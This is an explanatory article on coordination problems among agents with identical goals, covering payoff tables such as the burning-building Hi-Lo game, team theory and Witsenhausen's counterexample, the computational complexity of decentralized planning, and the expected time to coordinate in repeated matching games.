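# Coordination problems among agents with a shared objective

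## What is a coordination problem between agents who want the same thing?

A coordination problem arises when two or more agents each choose an action, the result depends on all their choices together, and more than one combination of choices would work. The agents may be people, firms or computer programs. Even if they all want exactly the same result, they can fail to reach it because each has to act on a guess about what the others will do. Most of the vocabulary for these problems comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on more than one decision-maker.

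Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014), in *Explaining Strategic Coordination*, describe a simple case. A fire has trapped three children in a building, two of them in one room (call it room A) and the third in another room some distance away (room B). A neighbour breaks in and has time to reach only one of the rooms. The rescue will work only if another neighbour, who has a fire extinguisher and has found a different way in, heads straight for the same room. The two cannot talk to each other, and both want to save as many children as possible. The number of children saved is then:

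| | Neighbour 2 goes to A | Neighbour 2 goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| **Neighbour 1 goes to A** | 2 | 0 |
| **Neighbour 1 goes to B** | 0 | 1 |

Each cell stands for a joint action, which is a list of one action for each agent. The number in the cell is the neighbours' common payoff. A table for two players normally needs two numbers per cell, but one is enough here because both neighbours value every outcome alike. *Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) defines a common-interest game as one in which the players' payoffs are equal in every cell. The joint action with the highest expected common payoff is the team optimum. In the fire, the team optimum is for both neighbours to go to A.

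Even if neighbour 1 knows the team optimum, where to run depends on where neighbour 2 is likely to go. Suppose neighbour 1 thinks neighbour 2 will go to A with probability *p*. The expected utility of an action is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability, so going to A is worth 2*p* and going to B is worth 1 − *p*. A is better when *p* is above one third. If neighbour 1 knows that the only other way in comes out right beside room B, and so puts *p* at one quarter, then A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.75. A person whose only aim is to save as many children as possible should then run towards the single child. In game theory, an agent's best reply is the action with the highest expected utility, given what that agent expects the others to do.

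When every agent's choice is a best reply to the others' choices, the joint action is an equilibrium. Both going to A is an equilibrium, and so is both going to B. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis describes an equilibrium as a combination of choices in which nobody, on learning what the others did, wishes that they alone had acted differently. If both neighbours go to B, one more child could have lived, but neither neighbour could have brought that about alone, since going to A alone would have saved nobody. An equilibrium can therefore fall short of the team optimum, which is the best possible result for the group. In a common-interest game, the team optimum is itself always an equilibrium, because no agent can improve on it by changing their choice.

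In another equilibrium, the neighbours choose at random. If each goes to A with probability one third, the other does equally well in either room. On average, they save two thirds of a child, which is worse than if both went to B.

All this assumes more than that both neighbours know the table. Suppose both know about both rooms, but neighbour 2 believes that neighbour 1 has heard only the child in B. Neighbour 2 then has good reason to go to B. If neighbour 1 realises this, neighbour 1 should go to B as well, and two children die although both rescuers knew where they were. To exclude such cases, game theorists usually assume that the facts of the game are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. Even this assumption is not enough, because each neighbour has a reason to go to A only if they have a reason to expect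 the other there, and it is surprisingly hard to justify that expectation without circular reasoning.

Not every common-interest game has such a gap. If room A had two doors, the neighbours would not need to agree on a door, although each pair of doors would be a separate equilibrium. Lewis therefore requires a coordination problem to have at least two strict equilibria, meaning that any agent who alone departed from one would do worse. He also proves that two players with finitely many options and only one equilibrium can find it by elimination. At least one option is never a best reply, so both players can rule it out and repeat the step in the smaller game until each has one option left. The proof does not extend to three players.

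### Identical and merely similar preferences

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes teammates who win a prize together or not at all from agents competing for a prize that only one of them can win. The competitors have similar preferences, since each wants the prize, but only the teammates have identical preferences over outcomes. Hammond and colleagues use "miscoordination" mainly for failures among agents with identical preferences, and measure it by how far the agents fall short of the best result open to them. They allow that it can also occur when objectives overlap a great deal without being identical. They add that people rarely have exactly the same objective, since even teammates may care who scores the winning point, whereas a developer can give several AI agents precisely the same goal.

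Two agents can rank outcomes in the same order and still choose differently. Two neighbours might, for example, have to choose between saving one child for certain and a 60 per cent chance of saving two, with nobody saved otherwise. A neighbour who values saving two children at 2, one at 1 and none at 0 takes the gamble, which is worth 1.2 against 1. A neighbour who values saving one child at 1.8, with the other values unchanged, refuses it. The economist Thomas Schelling concluded in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued in 1980) that a game of strictly common interest needs agreement on the numbers as well as on the ranking. The units do not matter, so doubling all of one agent's numbers changes none of its choices.

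The coordination problem does not depend on why the agents share an objective. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, imagines two footballers who must guess each other's move to score. They may want to score because it helps the team or because each will collect a bonus. The payoff table is the same in both cases, so selfishness does not explain why their problem is hard.

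In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, selfishness is exactly the trouble. Two prisoners each decide whether to confess. With the payoffs that Lewis uses, prisoner 1's given first, the game looks like this:

| | Prisoner 2 confesses | Prisoner 2 stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner 1 confesses** | −8, −8 | −1, −10 |
| **Prisoner 1 stays silent** | −10, −1 | −2, −2 |

Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does (−8 rather than −10 if the other confesses, −1 rather than −2 if the other stays silent), so neither has to guess anything about the other. Both therefore confess and get −8, when each would have got −2 if both had stayed silent. A promise to stay silent would not help unless something enforced it, because each would gain by breaking it. In the fire, one audible shout of "room A" would be enough, because neither neighbour has any reason to lie or to go elsewhere.

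Many games fall between these two. Schelling illustrates this with Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty, who are on separate trains and must each decide whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins a prize when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins it when they get off at the same one, their interests are directly opposed. If both win whenever they get off together, their interests are the same. If both win by getting off together but Holmes would gain more at one station and Moriarty at another, their motives are mixed. Each has to guess what the other is guessing in all three versions, so the need to guess does not depend on conflict.

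Writers define "common interest" differently. Colman and colleagues require only that one outcome be better for every player than all the others. The stag hunt, a game that goes back to Rousseau, meets this definition. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. In the version that Colman and colleagues print, both hunters do best by catching the stag, which gives them 9 each. But if one deserts for a hare, he gets 8 and the other gets nothing, so they do not value that outcome equally. A stricter definition requires the players to get the same payoff as each other in every outcome, and only that definition describes agents with a shared objective.

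### The basic forms

The simplest coordination problem is the matching game, which players win by picking the same option. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) restates the version that Lewis made central, in which two players choose between two options and each get a payoff of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Choosing a side of the road is the standard example. Drivers care a great deal about following the same rule as oncoming traffic, and hardly at all about which side the rule picks. Two players who pick at random match half the time, and with ten equally good options they match one time in ten.

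In an anti-coordination game, the players win by picking different options. Lewis's example is a telephone call that gets cut off. Both people want to keep talking, and they will if exactly one of them calls back. If both call, both get a busy signal, and if both wait, nothing happens.

Lewis thought the difference between matching and anti-coordination was fairly shallow. Suppose a phone call is cut off, and each person chooses between the rules "call back if I made the original call" and "call back if I did not". They succeed when they follow the same rule, so the anti-coordination game has become a matching game. This redescription is correct, but it requires something that distinguishes the caller from the person called. Lewis also describes campers who want to avoid searching the same ground for firewood. If nothing distinguishes one camper from another, they have no obvious rule of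 this sort to share, since a rule such as "go north" would send them all to the same place.

The burning building is a Hi-Lo game, a matching game in which matching on one option, High, gives the players a higher payoff than matching on the other, Low. Colman and colleagues also describe one in doubles tennis. The server aims wide or down the centre line, and the partner at the net prepares for a return from one or the other. In their example, the pair are twice as likely to win the point if both choose wide as if both choose the centre, and they have no chance if they choose differently.

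The gap between High and Low can be much smaller. Sugden's footballers have an 11 per cent chance of scoring if both go right, 10 per cent if both go left, and none otherwise. If a match on High is worth *a* and a match on Low is worth *b*, High is the best reply when the other player picks it with probability above *b*/(*a* + *b*). That threshold is one third for the tennis players and about 0.48 for the footballers, close to the one half in a plain matching game. Choosing the same side therefore matters much more to the footballers than which side they choose.

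In the examples so far, players who mismatched only missed the prize, but a mismatch can also leave them worse off than if neither had tried. Lewis gives a payoff table of this kind without a story. It could describe a roofer who wants to step down onto a ladder whose foot is out of sight, and a helper on the ground who either holds the ladder or does another job.

| | Helper holds the ladder | Helper does another job |
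|---|---|---|
| **Roofer steps down** | 3 | −26 |
| **Roofer stays put** | 0 | 1 |

The team does best if the roofer steps down and the helper holds. But if the roofer believes with probability *p* that the helper is holding, stepping down is worth 3*p* − 26(1 − *p*) and staying put is worth 1 − *p*, so the roofer should step only when *p* is above 0.9. Even at 0.8, the roofer's best reply is to stay on the roof. The helper should hold as soon as the chance that the roofer will step exceeds one in thirty. Two agents with the same objective and the same payoff table can need very different amounts of confidence before they do their parts.

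Lewis measures how hard an equilibrium is to reach by how confident each agent must be that the others will do their part. The confidence required rises quickly with the number of agents. He imagines a millionaire who will divide a fortune among a thousand men if each of them sends ten dollars, but who will keep whatever arrives if even one does not. This is not strictly a common-interest game, because each man's ten dollars are his own, though they are tiny compared with the fortune. If every man were 99 per cent certain to pay, independently of the rest, the chance that all 999 others paid would be about one in 23,000, and Lewis says he would keep his ten dollars.

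### Where the study came from

For some time game theorists saw little here to study. Schelling reports that R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957), set aside games with coinciding preferences as trivial and treated the players as a single individual. But the neighbours in the fire can't be treated this way, because they cannot make one decision between them. The economist Jacob Marschak, in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955), had already begun to treat the team as a particularly simple form of organisation worth analysing first. His work grew into team theory, the study of how people with one objective but different information should act. According to the background paper for the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics, Schelling's book then turned attention away from games of pure opposition, such as chess, and placed pure coordination at the opposite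 end of the range. The book contains tables with the Hi-Lo structure, but Sugden credits David Hodgson, who used such a game in a 1967 argument about utilitarianism, with first noticing the paradox in it. The economist Michael Bacharach later gave the game its name. Lewis started from Schelling's work and wanted to explain how the meanings of words could rest on convention if conventions are agreements, since people would have needed a language to make the first agreement.

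## Why does one agent's best action depend on what the others do?

In the burning building, each neighbour should go to room A, where there are two children, only if the other goes there with probability above one third. The payoff table determines this threshold but not the probability. Until a neighbour has some estimate of that probability, going to A has no definite expected utility, since it could be worth anything from 0 to 2.

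Neighbour 1's best choice depends on what neighbour 2 does, much as the value of carrying an umbrella depends on the weather. But unlike the weather, neighbour 2's choice depends on expectations about what others will do, in this case neighbour 1, who is still deciding.

In the mixed equilibrium, each neighbour goes to A with probability one third, and neither can improve the average result alone. If neighbour 1 goes to A with probability *q* and neighbour 2 with probability *p*, they save 2*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) children on average, which is 2/3 in the mixed equilibrium. If neighbour 1 then changes *q* by *a* and neighbour 2 changes *p* by *b*, the average becomes 2/3 + 3*ab*. When only one of them changes, *ab* is zero and the average stays the same, so neither has a reason to change. They save more if both lean further towards A or both lean further towards B, so one third is the worst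 probability they could share.

The same thing can happen without any randomness. If the neighbours start from the plan "both go to B" and try to improve it by changing one person's part at a time, the search stops at once, although a better plan exists. Team theorists call such a stopping point a person-by-person optimum, meaning a joint plan that no agent can improve by changing only its own part. In *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures, and Optimal Solutions*, Yüksel and Saldi (2017) treat the term as a synonym for Nash equilibrium, the full name of the equilibrium described earlier.

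The team optimum always passes this test, but much worse plans can pass too, because the test covers so few alternatives. With ten agents and ten options each, there are ten billion possible plans, and the test compares a plan only with the 90 that differ from it in one agent's action.

### Choosing rules instead of acts

The neighbours know the same facts, but in most organisations people see different things, so a plan has to cover what each of them will do after each thing they might see. Marschak and the economist Roy Radner developed team theory for this situation. Ui (2008) explains in *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures* that members of an organisation control different actions, have different information and pursue different goals, and that Marschak and Radner kept the first two differences but assumed a shared goal. Radner (2018) adds that team members also have common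 beliefs, meaning that they start from the same probabilities.

In *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1982) describes a team that chooses a decision rule for every member before anyone observes anything. Each rule maps what a member may observe to what that member will do, so it can use only information that member will have. The team picks all the rules together to maximise the expected common payoff.

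In Arrow's example, several managers each control one resource. Each knows only their own supply and divides it between a joint product, which needs all the resources in equal amounts, and some other use. A small version might be a bicycle workshop where one manager has frames and the other has pairs of wheels. Every morning, each manager independently receives one or two units with equal probability and sees only their own stock. A finished bicycle earns 10, a unit a manager keeps back earns 2, and a unit sent to the workshop without a matching part earns nothing.

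Two sensible rules are "send one unit, whatever the stock" and "send everything". The expected payoffs are:

| | Wheels: send one | Wheels: send everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Frames: send one** | 12 | 11 |
| **Frames: send everything** | 11 | 12.5 |

If both send one unit, they make one bicycle and keep one unit on average, which gives 10 + 2 = 12. If both send everything, they make two bicycles on one day in four and one on the other days, which gives 12.5 on average. If only one of them sends everything, they still make one bicycle a day and waste half a unit on average.

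Suppose the first manager has two frames this morning. If the other manager's rule is to send everything, the second frame has an even chance of being matched with wheels, so sending it is worth 5 and keeping it is worth 2. If the rule is to send one pair, the second frame will be wasted. So the first manager needs to know what the other would do with two pairs of wheels, even on a morning when the other has only one.

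Both managers sending one unit is therefore a person-by-person optimum. So is both sending everything, and so is both sending nothing, though that is worth only 6. Both sending everything is the team optimum, worth 12.5, because none of the other 35 pairs of rules does better. Someone who could see both stocks would earn 13.5 on average by sending only units that match. The managers cannot gain this extra 1 by choosing better rules, because their information is separate. If they settle for 12, they lose another 0.5 through miscoordination, which they could avoid by both sending everything.

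The ranking of the two optima can reverse. If a unit kept back earns 3 instead of 2, both managers sending one unit yields 13, while both sending everything yields 12.5. But sending everything is still the best reply to a colleague who sends everything, since 5 is more than 3. Managers who had sensibly settled on sending everything at the old price would each see no reason to change alone, although switching together to sending one unit would raise the total from 12.5 to 13.

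Arrow solved the general version for managers with independent supplies. Each manager's rule in an optimal plan must be a best reply to the others' rules, and Arrow used this to show that every manager should send everything up to some cap and keep the rest. He then showed that the caps in an optimal plan must all be equal, so the team has to choose only one number. In the workshop, the best cap is two units when the price of a spare unit is below 2.5 and one unit when it is above.

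### When improving one rule at a time is enough

In some teams, changing one rule at a time does lead to the team optimum. Suppose two engineers control heaters at opposite ends of a building whose temperature is off by an unknown amount, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Each engineer has a thermometer with an independent error, also normal with variance 1. The team's loss is the square of the temperature error left after both corrections.

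An engineer who reads *y* should estimate the true amount at *y*/2, because half the variation in the readings comes from thermometer error. If both engineers correct by their full estimates, they overshoot, and their expected loss is 1/2, the same as if only one of them had acted. If engineer 2 corrects by a share *b* of their own reading, engineer 1's best reply is to correct by a share (1 − *b*)/2 of theirs. Starting from 1/2, successive best replies are 1/4, 3/8, 5/16 and so on, approaching 1/3. When both use 1/3, the expected loss is 1/3, as low as one person could achieve by reading both thermometers.

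Radner proved in 1962 that a whole class of teams behaves like this. In the versions that Ui and Yüksel and Saldi give, the theorem has these conditions:

- The team is static, meaning that no member's action affects what another member observes.
- Each member chooses from a continuous range, and the common payoff is a concave and differentiable function of the joint action, whatever the state of the world. Concave means that a point halfway between two joint actions always pays at least the average of the two. Differentiable means that the payoff has no kinks.
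- The expected payoff has an upper limit, and a technical condition keeps the relevant expectations finite.

Under these conditions, a joint plan is a team optimum if no member can gain from a small adjustment to their own rule, given what they know. If the payoff is strictly concave, the optimum is unique. When the payoff is quadratic and the signals are normally distributed, the best rules are linear, like the engineers' fixed shares, and the team can find them by solving linear equations. Krainak, Speyer and Marcus later replaced Radner's finiteness condition with one that is sometimes easier to check.

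The rescue does not meet the concavity condition, even if the neighbours can choose any probability. Halfway between "both go to A" and "both go to B", each neighbour tosses a coin, and together they save three quarters of a child on average, while the average for the two plans is one and a half. Between the two plans, the expected number of children saved falls and then rises. At its lowest point, where the neighbours' probabilities are one third, neither can improve the result by making a small change alone.

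The bicycle workshop fails for another reason. If the managers could divide their stock as finely as they liked, the payoff would be concave and there would be no valley to cross. Raising both caps from one unit to one and a half would lift the expected payoff from 12 to 12.25, and raising them to two would lift it to 12.5. But the payoff has a kink wherever the two managers send equal amounts, so a change that raises the payoff when both managers make it lowers the payoff when only one does.

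### When one agent's action is another agent's evidence

Radner's theorem also requires a static team. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a problem in which the team is not static, even though it has just two agents, one action each and a smooth quadratic cost. The encyclopaedia entry *Information Structures, the Witsenhausen Counterexample, and Communicating Using Actions* calls the agents the weak controller and the blurry controller. An object starts at a random distance from zero, and both agents aim to have it finish at zero. The weak controller sees exactly where the object is but is penalized for moving it. The blurry controller then moves it without penalty, but has only a noisy reading of where the weak controller left it.

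Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, write the team's expected cost as *k*² times the square of the first move, plus the square of the final distance from zero. In the classical version, the starting point has a standard deviation of 5, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and *k* is 0.2. The expected cost is about 0.96 if the weak controller does nothing and the blurry controller makes its best guess, and 1 if the weak controller moves the object all the way to zero. No pair of linear rules does noticeably better than 0.96.

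Now suppose they agree that the weak controller will move the object to +5 if it starts on the positive side and to −5 if it starts on the negative side. These moves have an average cost of about 0.40. The noise is small compared with the gap between +5 and −5, so the blurry controller hardly ever confuses the two, and it brings the object to zero. The total cost is still about 0.40, less than half that of the best linear plan. The weak controller's move signals the object's position, but only because the blurry controller knows what they agreed. The same move would be wasted effort with a partner who expected something else.

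Control theorists call the problem a counterexample because it was an exception to a pattern they had relied on. When a single controller remembers everything it has observed, linear rules are always optimal if the system moves linearly, costs are quadratic and noise is normally distributed. Witsenhausen showed that two controllers with different information can do better with nonlinear rules. Mitter and Sahai later found versions in which the best linear plan is worse than a nonlinear one by an arbitrarily large factor, according to Lu and Li.

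For more than fifty years nobody could say exactly when linear rules stop being optimal. Lu and Li prove that linear rules are always optimal if the starting point's standard deviation is at most one half (with noise of 1). Above that, they are optimal only when the penalty for moving is large enough for the weak controller. For a standard deviation of 5, the boundary is at a *k* of about 1.98, so the classical case, with a *k* of 0.2, is far inside the region where nonlinear rules do better. Lu and Li also show that in this region no optimal rule for the weak controller is "tame", meaning that it belongs to a very broad class of well-behaved functions that includes everything built from finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. The ratio of the position after the move to the position before it does not approach a limit as the starting point gets further from zero. This rules out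 an exact formula of the usual kinds, but simple rules may still come very close to the optimum.

### Agreeing on a plan still leaves a hard computation

Suppose the agents can meet beforehand, know everything about the problem except what they will later observe, and can commit to any joint plan. They no longer have to guess what plans the others will follow, but they still have to work out which joint plan is best.

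Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, study a simplified version of the problem that they call silent coordination. Each agent observes something and picks an option. For every combination of observations, a list gives the combinations of options that would be good enough. Tsitsiklis and Athans ask whether the agents can fix rules that always produce a good enough combination without communication. Someone who saw all the observations could look one up on the list.

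For separate agents, the difficulty of the question depends on how many options they have. In *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that a computer can settle it in polynomial time for two agents with two options each, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. With two options, choosing one agent's response to an observation can force the other agent's response to another observation, and a computer can follow this chain until it closes or reaches a contradiction, but a third option can make the chain branch.

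As soon as one of the two agents has three options, the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. A quick method for solving one of them would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. Tsitsiklis and Athans added that silent coordination is NP-complete even with three agents who have two options each.

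When agents can't always succeed, minimizing how often they fail is hard even for two agents with two options each. Tsitsiklis and Athans prove this with two sensors that each send one bit to a central processor, which raises an alarm only if both bits are 1. Suppose each sensor has 20 possible readings. If the readings are independent of each other once one knows whether the danger is real, each sensor needs only a threshold on how strongly its reading points to danger. That leaves 21 candidate rules per sensor and 441 pairs to compare. Without independence, there may be 2⁴⁰ pairs, or about 1.1 trillion. The general problem is NP-complete even when someone who saw both readings would never err.

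Tsitsiklis and Athans trace the difficulty to the difference between a person-by-person optimum, which no agent can improve alone, and a team optimum, which is the best plan for the whole team. When a problem is not concave, there is no simple test for whether a person-by-person optimum is also a team optimum. They also point out that NP-completeness describes the worst case, and typical cases may be much easier. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1986), in *Intractable Problems in Control Theory*, proved that Witsenhausen's problem is also NP-complete when positions and moves are whole numbers, which helps explain why earlier attempts to solve it by computer failed.

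These teams act once, but many teams, such as two robots pushing a box, act repeatedly and learn more as they go. The usual model for them is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step the world is in one of a finite number of states, and each agent gets its own observation and picks an action. The state and the agents' actions together determine the reward, which all the agents share, and the probability of each possible next state. An agent's rule must give an action for every sequence of observations it might have had. With two possible observations per step and ten steps, there are 2,046 sequences. If the agent has two actions, the number of possible rules has more than 600 digits.

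Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2000, ask whether the agents have a joint plan with an expected total reward of at least some given amount, over a fixed number of steps. They compare this with the same question for a single decision-maker:

| Who acts | What they observe | Complexity |
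|---|---|---|
| One agent | The whole state | P-complete |
| One agent | Part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents | Each has its own partial observations | NEXP-complete |

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. NEXP is like NP, except that checking a proposed solution may take exponential time, so the solution may be exponentially long. "Complete" again means among the hardest in the class. These results assume that there are fewer steps than states. The problem is still at least as hard as any in NEXP without this limit, but the proof that it is no harder than NEXP requires it.

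The single agent with partial observations has just as many possible rules, but it doesn't have to search through them. It can sum up everything it has seen as a probability for each state and work out the best action for each summary. That isn't enough for an agent in a team, because its best action also depends on what the others have seen and how their rules make them respond. A change in one agent's rule can change another's best action after many different sequences of observations.

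The proof of hardness uses a puzzle about tiling a huge square board, where only certain tiles may lie next to each other. Each of two agents receives the position of a randomly chosen square, one digit at a time, and then names a tile for that square. If the squares are the same, the tiles must match. If they are neighbours, the tiles must be allowed next to each other. One corner must also have a particular tile. The agents get 0 if they meet these conditions and −1 otherwise. Neither knows which square the other has, so they can guarantee 0 only if both work from the same correct tiling of the whole board. On a board with a trillion squares, about 40 binary digits are enough to identify a square, so a problem with a short description can require an enormous plan.

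Tiling is NEXP-complete, and this puzzle turns any tiling problem into a planning problem for two agents. Since P and NEXP are known to differ, no algorithm can solve every such planning problem in polynomial time. Most hardness results, including those about silent coordination, instead depend on the unproved assumption that P and NP differ. Nobody has proved that P and PSPACE differ either, so a fast method for the single agent with partial observations could still exist, though this is unlikely.

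In a longer paper of the same title, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues showed that the result holds for two agents even if their combined observations always reveal the exact state of the world, so the difficulty can arise purely from how the information is divided. They add that the problem takes more than exponential time in the worst case if EXP (the problems solvable in exponential time) differs from NEXP, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved.

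Planning is easier for some teams. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, study agents whose actions do not affect one another's part of the world or one another's observations, and give polynomial-time algorithms for some classes of goal-reaching problems. If many agents are interchangeable, it is enough to track how many of them do each thing. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) proves that the size of the model then grows only polynomially with the number of agents if the numbers of steps, actions, observations and groups of interchangeable agents stay fixed, although the best plan may still be hard to find.

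A team might settle for any plan that no agent can improve alone, instead of seeking the optimum. In a common-interest game with finitely many joint actions, agents can always reach such a plan by changing one agent's action at a time, as long as each change raises the common payoff, but this can take a very long time. Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*, recall that finding an equilibrium in which no player randomizes is PLS-complete in potential games, a wider class in which one function tracks every player's gains and losses. PLS contains the problems that can be solved through a series of improvements, each easy to find, with no guarantee that the series is short. Giving every player that one function as their payoff leaves the equilibria unchanged, so common-interest games can be just as hard if they are too large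 to write out as a table.

Kontogiannis, Panageas and Pollatos (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Avoiding Strict Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization*, show that finding a local equilibrium can be computationally hard even with two players who each choose one number. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, and both players want to reduce the same smooth cost. A pair of numbers is a local equilibrium if neither player can cut the cost by more than ε by moving their own number by at most *r*. If ε is at least *r*, every pair qualifies, because in these games the cost changes no faster than the numbers do. If ε shrinks faster than *r*² but no faster than *r*³, finding a local equilibrium is at least as hard as any problem in PLS. If ε shrinks as a higher power of *r* than the cube, it is as hard as any search problem that a computer could solve in polynomial time with instant answers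 to questions in NP. A local equilibrium is also only a local version of a person-by-person optimum, so it may be far from the best the team could do.

Game theorists have also tried to rule out bad equilibria by checking which ones survive small mistakes by the players. Reinhard Selten proposed one such test, and an equilibrium that passes it is called perfect. In the burning building, the test does not rule out "both go to B", because neighbour 1 should still go to B as long as neighbour 2 goes to room A by mistake less than a third of the time. Anagnostides and colleagues show that with three players who have identical interests, checking whether a given equilibrium is perfect can be NP-hard.

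Unlimited computing power would remove all these obstacles, but agents would still need to select the same optimal joint action when there are several. A central planner can treat a common-interest game as a single decision about the joint action. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, warns that this gives the right value for the team but loses information about which of several optimal joint actions each agent will select. The two people whose telephone call has been cut off can each work out that exactly one of them should ring back. They could avoid a mix-up by agreeing beforehand who will do it. Without an agreement, one may pick the plan in which the original caller rings and the other the plan in which the original caller waits. Each then carries out their part of a different optimal plan, so both ring or both wait.

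## How much time is lost when agents cannot agree in advance?

When both people on a dropped telephone call ring back at once, they can try again, so they lose only time. Two people who meet head-on in a corridor have the same problem. They pass each other if both step to their own left or both to their own right, and otherwise they are still face to face. In *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021) mention a joking name for the corridor problem, the "pavement tango", and treat it as a matching game that the players repeat until they win.

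Suppose two people are blocking each other's way and both follow the rule "if blocked, step to the other side". Both switch, so they block each other again, and this goes on for ever. The rule "if blocked, stay put" also leaves them stuck. "Keep left" would work at once if both followed it, but so would "keep right", and two strangers may not choose the same one.

They can escape by tossing coins. If each picks a side at random in every round, they pass with probability one half each time, so they need two rounds on average, and about one pair in a thousand is still stuck after ten. No other rule that treats both people and both sides alike is faster. If each blocked person switches sides with probability *s*, they pass when exactly one of them switches, which has probability 2*s*(1 − *s*), at most one half. The coin tosses must be independent. Kuusisto and Rönnholm point out that two computers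 running the same pseudorandom number generator might switch sides in the same rounds and never pass each other.

### What a failed attempt reveals

With more than two options, players can do better than toss coins until they match. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) studies how players with identical preferences should play repeated coordination games when they are unsure how their partners will choose among several equilibria. *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (Goyal and Janssen, 1996) explains that, under this uncertainty, a player has to treat alike any options that nothing distinguishes, and players in identical positions have to use the same strategy. Such a strategy is called symmetric, and it can include random choices.

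The players must therefore pick at random in the first round. After a failure, they share a history, so "the option that nobody has picked" means the same thing to both of them, even if they have no shared names for the options. That option becomes a focal point, meaning it stands out in a way the players expect each other to notice. Haller and Crawford describe players who use such precedents to reach coordination and to keep it.

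Kuusisto and Rönnholm illustrate this delay with a version of rock-paper-scissors that two players win by showing the same sign. Suppose one shows rock and the other paper. They fail again if both repeat their signs or if each copies the other, but they can guarantee a match by both showing scissors, the sign neither has used. With this strategy, they win in the first round with probability 1/3 and otherwise in the second, so they need 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3 rounds on average. Players who picked at random every time would need an average of three.

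Kuusisto and Rönnholm call the general form of this rule loop avoidance. With an odd number of options, players following it pick at random among the options that nobody has tried. Under their other main rule, wait-or-move, each player picks at random once and from then on tosses a coin between their own first choice and the other player's. With *m* options, the first picks match with probability 1/*m*. If they don't, the players face the same two-option problem as in the corridor and need two more rounds on average. The expected time is therefore 1 + 2(1 − 1/*m*), or 3 − 2/*m*. With a hundred options, this is 2.98 rounds, compared with 100 for players who ignore the history.

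For every number of options, Kuusisto and Rönnholm worked out the shortest possible expected time and the smallest number of rounds within which two players can be certain to match:

| Options | Shortest expected time (rounds) | Rule that achieves it | Shortest guaranteed time (rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Wait-or-move | None |
| 3 | 1.67 | Loop avoidance | 2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | Wait-or-move and many others | None |
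| 5 | 2.33 | Loop avoidance | 3 |
| 6 | 2.67 | Wait-or-move | None |
| 7 | 2.71 | Wait-or-move | 4 |

Adding an option can save time. Players agree faster with three options than with two, and faster with five than with four. Under loop avoidance, each failure uses up two options. If the number of options, *m*, is odd, players who keep failing are left with one untried option and both pick it, so they agree by round (*m* + 1)/2 at the latest.

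With an even number of options, no rule can guarantee a match by any fixed round. The options can be arranged in pairs, and player 2's first choice may happen to be the partner of player 1's. The players' situations are then mirror images, so if the rule might lead player 1 to pick some option next, it is just as likely to lead player 2 to pick that option's partner. They can therefore miss in every later round too, although a long run of misses is very unlikely. With an odd number of options, one option has no partner, and the players can both choose it.

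With seven options, loop avoidance takes three rounds on average and never more than four. Wait-or-move is faster on average, at 2.71 rounds, but has no upper limit. A team that has to finish by a deadline may therefore prefer loop avoidance.

These times are close to the worst that two players face in any game where each combination of choices makes both win or both lose. Players using wait-or-move need fewer than three rounds on average in every such game. Kuusisto and Rönnholm prove that, under optimal play, the matching game is the slowest game of its size for any number of options except three. With three options per player, one other game is slower, taking about 1.93 rounds. They do not analyze games with more than two players, which they expect to be highly complex.

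They also leave out options that are certain to lose, assuming that rational players would never choose them. Haller and Crawford's examples give a reason to doubt this, because their players sometimes choose a dominated strategy early, hoping to set a useful precedent. Suppose two players with four options can also sit out a round. Sitting out cannot win the round, but if exactly one player sits out, the other's pick becomes the only option anyone has chosen, and both can pick it next time. If each player sits out the first round with probability one quarter, starts again if both sat out, and uses wait-or-move after a mismatch, the expected time falls from 2.5 rounds to about 2.37.

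### Choosing among equally good rules

Goyal and Janssen object that agents usually have several optimal rules to choose from and need a convention to pick the same one. In the games they discuss, play continues after the first match and the players earn something for every further match. Suppose two players choosing between left and right have just matched on left. They could stay on left or alternate between right and left. They match in every later round if both follow the same plan, but fail to match in every second round if one stays and the other alternates.

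A longer record does not settle which rule the players are following, because a hundred matches on left fit both "always left" and "left a hundred times, then right", along with infinitely many other rules. Goyal and Janssen compare this with the problem of induction, the philosophical question of what justifies projecting a past pattern into the future. They imagine two players whose languages divide up the options differently, so that what player 1 always calls "top" is "tottom" to player 2 until a certain date and "bop" afterwards. If each player sticks to the same action in their own language, they stop matching on that date, and each may accuse the other of having changed.

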